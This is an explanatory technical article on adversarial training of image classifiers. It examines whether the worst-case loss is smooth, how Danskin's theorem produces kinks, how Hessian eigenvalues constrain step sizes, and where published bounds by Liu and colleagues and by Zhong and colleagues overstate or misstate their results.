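# Smoothness of the loss landscape in adversarial training, and the Hessian spectrum as evidence

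## What is the adversarial loss, and what does it mean for it to be smooth?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that it still works when someone tampers with its inputs. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, although the model classified the original correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled an image by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They attributed this to many tiny changes adding up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and if each can change by 8/255 of its range, a weighted sum of them can change by about 96 times the average size of a weight.

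Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number measuring how wrong its predictions are, on the training data. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst inputs an attacker can find near that data. This adversarial loss can be a much less smooth function of the parameters than the ordinary loss. Since about 2020, researchers have disagreed about how smooth it is, how much any lack of smoothness hinders training, and whether measuring curvature can resolve these questions.

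### The min-max problem

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. The largest perturbation an attacker may make is called the budget, ε. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) gives 8/255 as the common choice for CIFAR-10 when the limit applies to each colour value separately. Each value may then move by up to 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, about 3% of the range. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest entry in absolute value.

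Write θ for the model's parameters, (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the i-th of N training images and its label, and ℓ for the loss on one image. The clean loss is the average

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ),

and the adversarial loss puts a maximum inside the sum:

L_adv(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ max { ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }.

Adversarial training minimises L_adv over θ. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) borrowed this min-max form from robust optimisation, and their paper *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* made it the standard statement of the task. The adversarial loss is never below the clean loss, because the attacker may choose δ = 0. For any fixed θ, it also never falls as ε grows, because a larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

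### One step of training

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximate attack. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y)).

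For logistic regression, a linear classifier, this finds the true worst case. For a network it treats the loss as a straight line across the whole budget, which it usually is not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where Π clips any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. (The name comes from minimising the negative of the loss; the attack climbs.)

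Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10. One update of the parameters then goes like this:

1. Draw a small batch of training images.
2. Attack each one. Start from a random point within the budget and run the seven PGD steps against the current model.
3. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the attacked images with respect to θ, holding those images fixed.
4. Move θ a short way against that gradient, discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

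Step 3 computes the gradient as if the worst image were fixed, even though that image depends on θ. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about maxima, justifies this under conditions that real networks meet only roughly.

Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of attack. Mądry and colleagues report the following accuracies for a wide residual network on the CIFAR-10 test images, at a budget of 8/255.

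| Training images | Clean test images | FGSM attack | 20-step PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM-attacked | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-attacked | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The middle row is odd because the network does better on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones but fails on every PGD-attacked image. Zhong and colleagues call this kind of failure catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist a weak attack without gaining real robustness.

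PGD has the same limitation in milder form. The loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which is the maximum over all allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues thought the bound was good. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is decent evidence about what PGD can find, but since every run used the same method, it doesn't tell us much about maxima that PGD tends to miss. They conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist.

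In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On all four robust models in their first comparison, it reached a higher average loss than PGD with momentum did at any of the fixed step sizes they tried. They also ran an ensemble of four attacks against more than 50 published models. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than the original papers had reported. Most published pictures and measurements of "the adversarial loss" show the loss PGD attains, which can be far below the true maximum if the attack is poorly chosen.

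### Two landscapes, and a loss that is not an error rate

"Loss landscape" can refer to how ℓ(θ, x, y) changes with the image x or with the parameters θ. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) calls the first, with the model held fixed, the input loss landscape, and the second the weight loss landscape. Adversarial training flattens the input loss landscape by design, since it penalises any steep rise in loss near a training image. It has no comparable penalty for the weight loss landscape, which is the one the optimiser moves across. The dispute about smoothness concerns the weight loss landscape of the adversarial loss, L_adv as a function of θ.

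The adversarial loss also differs from the robust error, the share of images for which some allowed perturbation produces a wrong answer. Users care about the robust error, but it is hard to train on directly because each image counts as either right or wrong, so the error rate is flat almost everywhere in θ and jumps where a prediction flips. Training instead uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. If the worst-case cross-entropy for an image is under ln 2, about 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget succeeds.

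*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) points out that a high loss does not guarantee that the model is wrong. In a ten-class version of its example, one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 11%, a rival with 9% and the other eight with 10% each. The model still answers correctly, with a loss of 2.21. Another perturbation leaves the correct class with 49% and a rival with 51%, so the model answers incorrectly, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the second, which would have succeeded.

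It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. When Croce and Hein gave PGD with momentum a loss based on the gap between the top two classes' scores, average robust accuracy across their models fell from 54.8% to 50.4%. But part of that drop comes instead from the gradient of cross-entropy, which vanishes when a model is very confident and leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Either way, a proof that the adversarial loss is smooth or rough applies to the surrogate and bears only indirectly on robust error.

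### Continuity, Lipschitz gradients and kinks

A function is continuous if small enough changes in θ produce changes in its value as small as one likes. Lipschitz continuity is stricter and puts a speed limit on the change. For some constant C and every pair of points,

|f(θ₁) − f(θ₂)| ≤ C ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

A function has a Lipschitz gradient if the same kind of limit holds for its slope:

‖∇f(θ₁) − ∇f(θ₂)‖ ≤ L ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

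Optimisation theory calls a loss with this last property "smooth". The slope at the current point then stays approximately right for some distance around it. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant L, every gradient descent step with a step size below 2/L lowers the loss, unless the gradient is already zero.

A function of a single parameter θ can have a Lipschitz gradient without being Lipschitz itself, and the reverse is also possible. The slope of θ² is 2θ, so moving θ by some distance changes the slope by exactly twice that distance, and the gradient is Lipschitz with constant 2. The function itself is Lipschitz on any bounded interval but not over the whole line, because it gets steeper without limit. The function |θ| is Lipschitz with constant 1, because its value never changes faster than θ does, but its gradient is not Lipschitz. Its slope is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right,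 so two points at distance d on either side of zero are 2d apart and have slopes that differ by 2. The ratio of these differences is 1/d, which grows without limit as d shrinks, so no constant L can bound it. A point where a function is continuous but its gradient jumps is called a kink.

The literature uses "smooth" in several senses. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) calls Lipschitz continuity of the loss "first-order smoothness" and a Lipschitz gradient "second-order smoothness", as do Zhong and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also define plain "smooth" to mean only that the gradient exists and is continuous, which is weaker than a Lipschitz gradient. A loss can therefore have no kinks and still not be smooth in the optimisation sense, which requires a Lipschitz gradient. For example, the slope of |θ|^1.5 is continuous at zero, so the function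 has no kink, but the slope changes infinitely fast there, so the gradient is not Lipschitz.

Kinks also occur without adversarial training. Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The ReLU has a kink at zero, which creates kinks in the network's clean loss. To isolate the effect of the attack, theorists usually start by assuming a network without kinks.

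### Curvature and the step size

For a function with second derivatives, curvature offers a way to put a number on smoothness. The Hessian is the square table of those derivatives, with one row and one column for each parameter. Take the quadratic

f(θ₁, θ₂) = 5.25 θ₁² + 9.5 θ₁θ₂ + 5.25 θ₂².

Its Hessian has rows (10.5, 9.5) and (9.5, 10.5) at every point. The bowl lies at an angle to the axes, so neither row directly gives its steepness. The second derivative is 20 along the diagonal where θ₁ = θ₂ and 1 along the other diagonal. These directions are the Hessian's eigenvectors, and 20 and 1 are its eigenvalues. With coordinates u and v measured along these two diagonals, the function is 10u² + ½v², which curves sharply along u and gently along v.

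*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses a quadratic with these same eigenvalues to show how curvature affects gradient descent. The slope along u is 20u, so a step of size η replaces u with (1 − 20η)u. The same step replaces v with (1 − η)v. At η = 0.09, the factor for u is −0.8, so u changes sign at every step but shrinks to 11% of its starting size after ten steps. At η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and u grows sixfold in ten steps. Although v shrinks in both cases, the run diverges at η = 0.11 because u keeps growing.

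The same reasoning covers any number of parameters. Along an eigenvector with positive eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, which lies between −1 and 1 only if η < 2/λ. The largest eigenvalue sets the tightest limit, so plain gradient descent on a quadratic bowl is stable only for step sizes below 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. In this example, the limit is 2/20, or 0.1. With Polyak momentum at the common setting of 0.9, gradient descent is stable for step sizes up to 3.8/λ. A large top eigenvalue therefore requires small steps, which slow progress in directions where the curvature is low.

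For the quadratic bowl, the top eigenvalue equals the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. More generally, *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) notes that if the gradient has Lipschitz constant L and the Hessian exists everywhere, no eigenvalue can exceed L in absolute value. Large eigenvalues therefore imply a large L, but small eigenvalues at a single point imply very little about L. For example, the second derivative of |θ| is zero on both sides of the kink and does not exist at the kink itself, so a Hessian computed right next to the kink would be zero.

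Real networks also don't follow the rule for quadratics, because their Hessian changes as the parameters move. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks on clean data with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, the top eigenvalue rose to about 2/η and stayed near it. Training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling overall, with some fluctuations. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) offers a derivation of why the eigenvalue settles there. In this setting, the top eigenvalue of a trained network depends partly on the chosen step size.

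The best-known argument about adversarial training comes from Liu and colleagues, who held that larger budgets make the landscape harder to optimise. Their evidence was that Hessian eigenvalues grew with the budget. Kanai and colleagues objected to the theory because its central inequality is an upper bound, which permits the gradient to jump but does not prove that it does. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, tracked the top eigenvalue through full-batch adversarial training, computing it with the attacked images held fixed. It rose at first, then oscillated and drifted down to well below 2/η, the value near which clean training tends to stay. These measurements do not directly contradict each other, since Liu and colleagues compared finished models across budgets and Feng and Paudice tracked individual runs. But if high curvature is what makes adversarial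 training hard, its decline during a run needs explaining.

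## Why does the worst-case attack put kinks in the loss?

The perturbation that produces the highest loss usually shifts gradually as the parameters θ change, but sometimes a quite different perturbation starts to produce a higher loss. The two produce equal loss at the switch, so the worst-case loss stays continuous. Its slope can jump, however, because the worst-case loss now follows the new perturbation's loss curve.

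### Danskin's theorem

Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on a single training image x with label y. Each allowed perturbation δ gives one curve in θ, ℓ(θ, x + δ, y), and φ follows whichever curve is highest. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives the slope of φ. As Mądry and colleagues state it, the set of perturbations must be compact (closed and bounded, in the case of images), and the gradient of ℓ with respect to θ must exist and vary continuously with θ and δ. The slope of φ in a direction h is then

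φ′(θ; h) = max { h · ∇θ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) : δ is a worst-case perturbation at θ }.

If there is only one worst-case perturbation δ*, or if several tie but all give the same gradient, φ has an ordinary gradient, which equals the gradient of ℓ at x + δ*. This is why a training step can treat the attacked image as fixed. The gradient has no extra term for the way δ* moves with θ, because the curve for δ* touches φ at the current θ and never rises above it, and two smooth curves that touch without crossing have the same slope where they meet.

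If two worst-case perturbations give different gradients, φ has a kink, because it touches two curves with different slopes and cannot fall below either. The kink always opens upwards, like the one in |θ|, since a maximum of smooth curves cannot produce a ridge like the one in −|θ|.

Danskin's theorem requires the true worst-case perturbation, which PGD is not guaranteed to find. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem therefore "does not strictly apply" to adversarial training, although the training works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which a perturbation weaker than the worst case gives a zero gradient, so training stalls. Mądry and colleagues addressed this problem by shrinking the set of allowed perturbations until the local maximum PGD finds has the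 highest loss in the set. The theorem then holds for an attacker confined to that smaller set. But the set can change from one step to the next, so successive steps may not reduce the same function.

### A kink in a one-parameter model

Liu and colleagues illustrate the kink with a model that has one parameter and one input, x = 1. The clean loss is log(1 + exp(θ)), so lower values of θ are better. An attacker with budget ε can replace the input by any x′ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the loss becomes log(1 + exp(θx′)). To raise it, the attacker picks the largest x′ when θ is positive and the smallest when θ is negative. Either way θx′ equals θ + ε|θ|, and the worst-case loss is

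φ(θ) = log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)).

The derivative of log(1 + exp(z)) at z = 0 is ½, so φ has slope (1 − ε)/2 just to the left of zero and (1 + ε)/2 just to the right.

| Budget ε | Worst input for θ < 0 | Slope just left of zero | Worst input for θ > 0 | Slope just right of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The jump in slope equals ε. At ε = 0.6 both slopes are positive, so gradient descent still pushes θ down through zero, as it does on the clean loss. At ε = 1.2 the slopes have opposite signs and zero is the minimum. The budget is now larger than the input, so the attacker can turn 1 into −0.2. Any θ other than zero gives the wrong sign for some allowed input, so the model does best by ignoring its input. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers with three or more classes: a large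 enough budget makes zero weights optimal, and the model then gives every image the same prediction.

At θ = 0 the loss is log 2 for every input, so every allowed x′ is a worst case, with gradient x′/2. The loss is convex in θ, and for such losses *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of Danskin's theorem that allows multiple worst cases. Under this theorem, the subdifferential of φ, which is the set of slopes of all lines that touch φ at a point and never rise above it, consists of the weighted averages of the gradients at the worst cases. Here it runs from 0.2 to 0.8 for ε = 0.6 and from −0.1 to 1.1 for ε = 1.2. Since φ is convex and the second range contains zero, θ = 0 minimizes φ when ε = 1.2.

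### When the gradient points uphill

Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary from Danskin's theorem that a small step against the gradient at any worst-case perturbation lowers the worst-case loss φ, provided that gradient isn't zero. They proved that a step along the gradient raises the loss and concluded that the opposite step lowers it. This inference is valid where φ is differentiable but can fail at a kink. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the loss at every learning rate.

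The one-parameter model with ε = 1.2 contradicts the corollary. At θ = 0, the attack can return x′ = 2.2, which gives a gradient of 1.1 and a step to the left, or x′ = −0.2, which gives a step to the right. The loss rises either way because zero is the minimum. The corollary can also fail when some other step would lower the loss. Suppose a model has two parameters and two worst-case perturbations, with gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). Danskin's formula gives a slope of +2 in the direction (−3, −1), so stepping against the first gradient raises the loss. A step in the direction (0, −1) lowers it, with slope −1.

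Exact ties are rare. φ is locally Lipschitz, so it is differentiable except on a set of measure zero, and a randomly chosen θ has probability zero of landing on a kink. Near-ties may be more common. In slides on the work of Robey and colleagues, co-author Volkan Cevher reports that attacks on the same image from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses. An optimiser found these perturbations and nobody has shown that they are true maxima, so they don't establish an exact tie. But they suggest that several perturbations often come close to the highest loss, in which case a small change in θ could change which one is worst.

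### How far can the gradient jump?

To bound the jump for a general network, Liu and colleagues make three assumptions, following Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2018). With the label left out of the notation, they are

|ℓ(θ₁, x) − ℓ(θ₂, x)| ≤ L_θ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖,

‖∇θ ℓ(θ₁, x) − ∇θ ℓ(θ₂, x)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖,

‖∇θ ℓ(θ, x₁) − ∇θ ℓ(θ, x₂)‖ ≤ L_θx ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

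The first two make the loss and its gradient Lipschitz in the parameters. The third limits how fast the parameter gradient changes as the *input* moves, with distance measured in the attacker's norm. Liu and colleagues' Proposition 2 then says that the adversarial loss is Lipschitz with the same constant L_θ, while its gradient satisfies only

‖∇L_adv(θ₁) − ∇L_adv(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε L_θx.

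To prove this, let x₁ be the worst input at θ₁ and x₂ the worst at θ₂, and suppose the worst-case loss is higher at θ₁. The difference between the two worst-case losses is ℓ(θ₁, x₁) − ℓ(θ₂, x₂). Since x₂ is the worst input at θ₂, ℓ(θ₂, x₁) ≤ ℓ(θ₂, x₂), so replacing x₂ with x₁ cannot make the difference smaller. This gives ℓ(θ₁, x₁) − ℓ(θ₂, x₁), which has the same input in both terms, so the first assumption bounds it by L_θ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

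The gradients at (θ₁, x₁) and (θ₂, x₂) can be compared in two steps. Changing the parameters while holding the input at x₁ changes the gradient by at most L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Changing the input from x₁ to x₂ then adds at most L_θx ‖x₁ − x₂‖. Both inputs lie within ε of the original image, so they are at most 2ε apart. Averaging over the training images preserves both bounds.

The term 2εL_θx does not shrink as θ₁ and θ₂ approach each other, so the inequality allows the gradient to change abruptly between neighbouring parameters. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering. In the one-parameter model, the slope at θ = 0 changes with the input at a rate of ½. Using ½ for L_θx would make the extra term equal to ε, the size of the actual jump. But L_θx has to bound the rate for every θ, and elsewhere the rate reaches about 1.1. With that constant, the proposition allows a jump of about 2.2ε,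 more than twice the actual one.

But a perfectly smooth loss also satisfies the inequality, and Kanai and colleagues object on this basis. They show that if the worst-case input moves by at most C times the distance θ moves, the second half of the proof gives L_θx · C ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ instead of 2εL_θx, so the adversarial loss has a Lipschitz gradient. A NeurIPS reviewer of Liu and colleagues had raised a similar point, that non-smoothness follows only if the bound is tight. The appendix by Liu and colleagues says the bound is tight, with equality only when the attack crosses the whole budget.

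Liu and colleagues also argue more directly that the gradient is discontinuous at θ if two conditions hold. The first is that there are parameters arbitrarily close to θ whose worst-case input is more than some fixed distance from θ's. The second is that different inputs give different gradients. The same reviewer thought the second condition came close to assuming the conclusion. It seems reasonable for most networks, but the argument depends mainly on the first condition and doesn't establish how often a network meets it.

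Because L_adv averages over N training images, its gradient changes by only 1/N of an image's jump when the attack on that image switches, or 1/50,000 for CIFAR-10. The gradient of L_adv could jump by the full 2εL_θx only if the attack on every image moved from one side of the budget to the other at the same θ. This can happen in a one-parameter linear model, where the worst-case input for every image switches at θ = 0. In a deep network, the attacks need not switch at the same θ, so one would expect a very large number of very small kinks, which are more noticeable in the gradient of a small batch.

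### The attacker's norm

Logistic regression shows how the kinks depend on the norm. The model gives an input the score w · x, the label y is +1 or −1, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−y w · x)). The attacker wants to lower y w · x as far as the budget allows. If the budget limits the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, the best attack moves the whole input in one direction along the line of w and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂. If it limits the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker moves each input value by the full ε according to the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The two worst-case losses are therefore

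log(1 + exp(−y w · x + ε‖w‖₂)) and log(1 + exp(−y w · x + ε‖w‖₁)).

The ℓ2 norm of w has a kink only at w = 0, while the ℓ1 norm has one wherever any single weight is zero. For a colour image with 3,072 values, the ℓ2 norm therefore has a kink at one point and the ℓ1 norm has kinks along 3,072 hyperplanes. Liu and colleagues derive the same general formula but then fix the norm of w at 1, because rescaling w doesn't change the predicted class. This makes the added term a constant, ε, so their formula no longer shows the kinks. The loss used in training still has them, since rescaling w does change the cross-entropy.

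Kanai and colleagues trace the difference to how the attack moves. Under an ℓ2 budget, it moves continuously along a sphere as w changes direction, by at most ε/‖w‖₂ per unit of change in w. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it stays at one corner of a cube until a weight changes sign, when one coordinate jumps by 2ε. Because the attack is fixed between jumps, the ℓ∞ loss obeys the clean loss's gradient bound L_θθ there. The ℓ2 loss adds a term to this bound that grows as w nears zero. In this model, the abrupt changes in an ℓ∞ attack therefore all happen at kinks, where the Hessian doesn't exist.

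The kinks also differ in size. When weight i passes through zero under an ℓ∞ budget, the slope along that weight jumps by 2ε times the probability the model assigns to the wrong class on the attacked input. An input contributes a jump of 0.02ε if the model still assigns 99% probability to the correct class, and ε if it assigns 50% to each class.

### When the attack moves smoothly

The shape of the budget is only part of the cause. The logistic loss is convex in x, so an attacker maximising it over a cube can always do so at a corner, and corners are isolated from one another. A loss that curves the other way leads to a different result. Suppose the attacker maximises θδ − (c/2)δ² over |δ| ≤ ε, where c ≥ 0 sets how strongly the loss bends downwards in δ. If c is zero, the maximum is ε|θ|, with a kink at zero. If c is positive, the best perturbation is δ = θ/c until it hits the limit, and

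φ(θ) = θ²/(2c) for |θ| ≤ cε, and φ(θ) = ε|θ| − cε²/2 beyond that.

The slope still goes from −ε to +ε, but gradually, over a stretch of length 2cε. The gradient of φ has Lipschitz constant 1/c.

More generally, if the loss is strongly concave in x, meaning that it bends downwards in every direction with curvature at least c across the whole budget, there is a single worst-case input. That input moves by at most L_θx/c per unit of change in θ, and the gradient of φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_θθ + L_θx²/c. This holds whether the budget is a sphere or a cube. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi obtain strong concavity by replacing the hard limit with a penalty on the squared size of the perturbation. If the penalty outweighs the loss's own curvature in x, the kinks disappear, but the attack is weaker.

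With a hard limit, deep networks have no such guarantee, and Mądry and colleagues say that their inner problem is not concave. Kanai and colleagues therefore prove local versions. If a local maximum lies strictly inside the budget and the loss bends downwards there with curvature at least c, the maximum moves smoothly with θ and the same constant applies nearby. They prove a similar result for maxima on the surface of an ℓ2 ball. Their method does not extend to the surface of the ℓ∞ cube, because the ℓ∞ norm is not twice differentiable.

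Both constants grow as c shrinks. Kanai and colleagues infer that flattening the loss as a function of the input, which makes a model robust, may make the loss gradient less stable as a function of the parameters. This happens in the quadratic example, where the constant is exactly 1/c. For a network, the inference concerns only an upper bound.

These local results track a single maximum as θ changes. If the loss has two separate peaks within the budget and the second becomes higher than the first, the worst-case perturbation jumps to the second peak and φ can have a kink, even under an ℓ2 budget. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also conjecture that the loss PGD attains under an ℓ∞ budget lacks a Lipschitz gradient because PGD clips the perturbation back into the budget. But clipping is continuous. The discontinuity in PGD comes from the sign function, which can flip a pixel's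 step when θ barely changes. The loss PGD reaches can therefore jump, while the true maximum loss is continuous in θ.

A plot by Kanai and colleagues shows why Danskin's theorem requires a unique gradient rather than a unique worst case. The model has two inputs and passes the score u = θ · x through swish, a smooth function similar to the ReLU, with a minimum near u = −1.28. The clean input is (−1, 1), with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6. At θ = (1.5, −1.5), the attacker can reach any score from −4.8 to −1.2, so a whole line of inputs reaches the minimum exactly. All of them give a gradient of zero, because swish is flat there. Kanai and colleagues cite their result on interior maxima to explain why the surface is smooth in this region. Strictly, that result doesn't apply, since the loss has no curvature along the line of tied inputs, but Danskin's theorem does. The loss is smooth here because it is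 constant, so gradient descent can't make progress in this region.

### ReLU networks

Proposition 2 assumes that the network's own gradient is Lipschitz, which is false for networks built from ReLUs. One NeurIPS reviewer of Liu and colleagues objected that the theory therefore fails to explain gradient scattering in the networks people mostly use. The paper's appendix deals with ReLUs by adding two constants to the assumptions: D_θθ for abrupt changes in the gradient as the parameters move, and D_θx for abrupt changes as the input moves. Corollary 1 then reads

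‖∇L_adv(θ₁) − ∇L_adv(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε L_θx + D_θθ + D_θx.

Liu and colleagues point out that the bound still grows with ε, but this answers the objection only in part. The D terms are present however small ε is, and nothing requires them to be small compared with 2εL_θx. If a ReLU network's gradients are scattered, the corollary doesn't show how much of the scatter comes from the attack and how much from the ReLU units.

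A more general version of Danskin's theorem holds for losses that are only locally Lipschitz. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* uses this version, in which an optimal perturbation still supplies a valid element of the subdifferential. Mądry and colleagues had set the problem aside, arguing that the points where the ReLU isn't differentiable have measure zero and training will never land on one.

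ReLUs do rule out one way an attack can move smoothly. With its parameters fixed, a ReLU network is linear in its input within each of many small regions, and cross-entropy is convex in the network's outputs, so the loss within each region is convex in the input. It therefore can't have the downward-curving interior maximum that Kanai and colleagues' result for attacks inside the budget requires. That result covers networks with smooth units but not ReLU networks.

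### Sparse attacks

An ℓ0 budget limits how many input values the attacker may change but not how much each may change. The attacker has to choose which values to alter, and a small change in θ can make a different set the best choice. Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes the adversarial loss rougher than under other norms. Their Lemma 3.4 resembles Proposition 2 but places the Lipschitz assumptions on the network's outputs, one per class, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With δ₁ and δ₂ for the worst perturbations at θ₁ and θ₂, it states that

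‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + L_θx ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4L_θ.

The middle term uses the actual distance between the two attacks, which Proposition 2 replaces with 2ε. That distance can be much larger for sparse attacks. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 budgets listed by Zhong and colleagues imply the following limits.

| Norm | Usual budget | Largest possible Euclidean distance between two perturbations |
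|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 360 values | 26.8 |
| ℓ1 | 24 | 6.9 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The ℓ0 figure comes from two attacks that each change 360 values by the full range, with no values in common, so 720 values differ by 1. These figures are upper bounds, and how far attacks move during training has to be measured.

The last term, 4L_θ, is an artefact of the proof. The gradient of cross-entropy contains an average of the output gradients, weighted by the model's class probabilities. To bound how much this average changes, Zhong and colleagues add its size before the change to its size after. Each is at most L_θ, so the sum is at most 2L_θ, and they do this twice, once for the change of input and once for the change of parameters. But adding the sizes of two vectors overstates their difference when the vectors are nearly equal. The 4L_θ therefore remains when the attack doesn't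 move, and even when θ₁ equals θ₂ and the left-hand side is zero. It would also appear in the bound for the clean loss of a perfectly smooth network.

A more careful proof removes it. The class probabilities change continuously with the outputs, and Zhong and colleagues already assume that the outputs are Lipschitz in the input, with constant L_x, and in the parameters, with constant L_θ. Tracking the change in the probabilities gives

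‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ (2L_θθ + L_θ²) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + (2L_θx + L_θ L_x) ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖.

Under this bound, the gradient can jump only where the attack jumps, so the argument that ℓ0 losses are rougher depends on how far and how often sparse attacks jump.

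## Do the kinks stop gradient descent from converging?

The textbook proof that gradient descent converges assumes a Lipschitz gradient. Each small step then lowers the loss by an amount that depends on the size of the gradient, and since the loss cannot fall forever, the gradient must eventually become small. At a kink, even an arbitrarily short step can raise the loss, so the proof fails. Liu and colleagues went further and concluded that the gradients do not vanish in adversarial training, but their theorem doesn't show this. There is also a convergence guarantee for functions with kinks, which they did not use.

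### A bound on large gradients

Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of images. It assumes that the estimate ĝ is correct on average and has variance σ², and that a run of T steps uses the fixed step size α = 1/(L_θθ√T). In the proof below, G is the norm of the true gradient of L_adv at a given step, and a = εL_θx is half the largest jump that Proposition 2 allows.

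1. If the gradient stayed constant during a step, the loss would fall by αG² on average.
2. By Proposition 2, the gradient along the way can differ from the gradient at the start by at most L_θθ times the distance moved, plus 2a. The first part can add at most ½α²L_θθ‖ĝ‖² to the loss, and the second at most 2aα‖ĝ‖.
3. Averaged over the choice of batch, the change in the loss is then at most −½αG² + 2aαG + ½α²L_θθσ².
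4. The loss can only fall by a finite amount over the whole run. Summing over all steps, dividing by αT and letting T grow shows that the average of ½G² − 2aG is at most zero.
5. The quantity ½G² − 2aG is never below −2a², and it is above (½γ² − 2γ)a² whenever G exceeds γa, for any γ of at least 2. If P is the share of steps at which G exceeds γa, then −2(1 − P) + (½γ² − 2γ)P < 0.

Liu and colleagues rearrange the last inequality to P < 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), but the correct result is P < 4/(γ − 2)². For example, if G is 6a at a quarter of the steps and 2a at the rest, the average in step 4 is exactly zero, which the proof allows. The printed formula would limit the share of gradients this large to about one in seven.

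Step 3 also replaces the average of ‖ĝ‖ with G, which Liu and colleagues present as an approximation. The average norm of a noisy estimate is never smaller than the norm of its average, so G may be too small. G + σ is a safe replacement, but it leaves an extra 2aσ on the right-hand side in step 4, however long the run. The bound then becomes 4(1 + σ/a)/(γ − 2)².

| Gradient threshold | Printed bound on the share above it | Corrected bound | Corrected bound with noise σ = 3a |
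|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 100% | none | none |
| 4a | 33% | 100% | none |
| 6a | 14% | 25% | 100% |
| 10a | 4.8% | 6.3% | 25% |

Without noise, the corrected bound is informative only for γ above 4. More seriously, it is an upper bound on how often large gradients occur. A run whose gradients shrink to zero also satisfies it, so the bound cannot show that gradients stay large. Liu and colleagues also write that the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold grows quadratically with ε, but they show this only for their upper bound on that probability.

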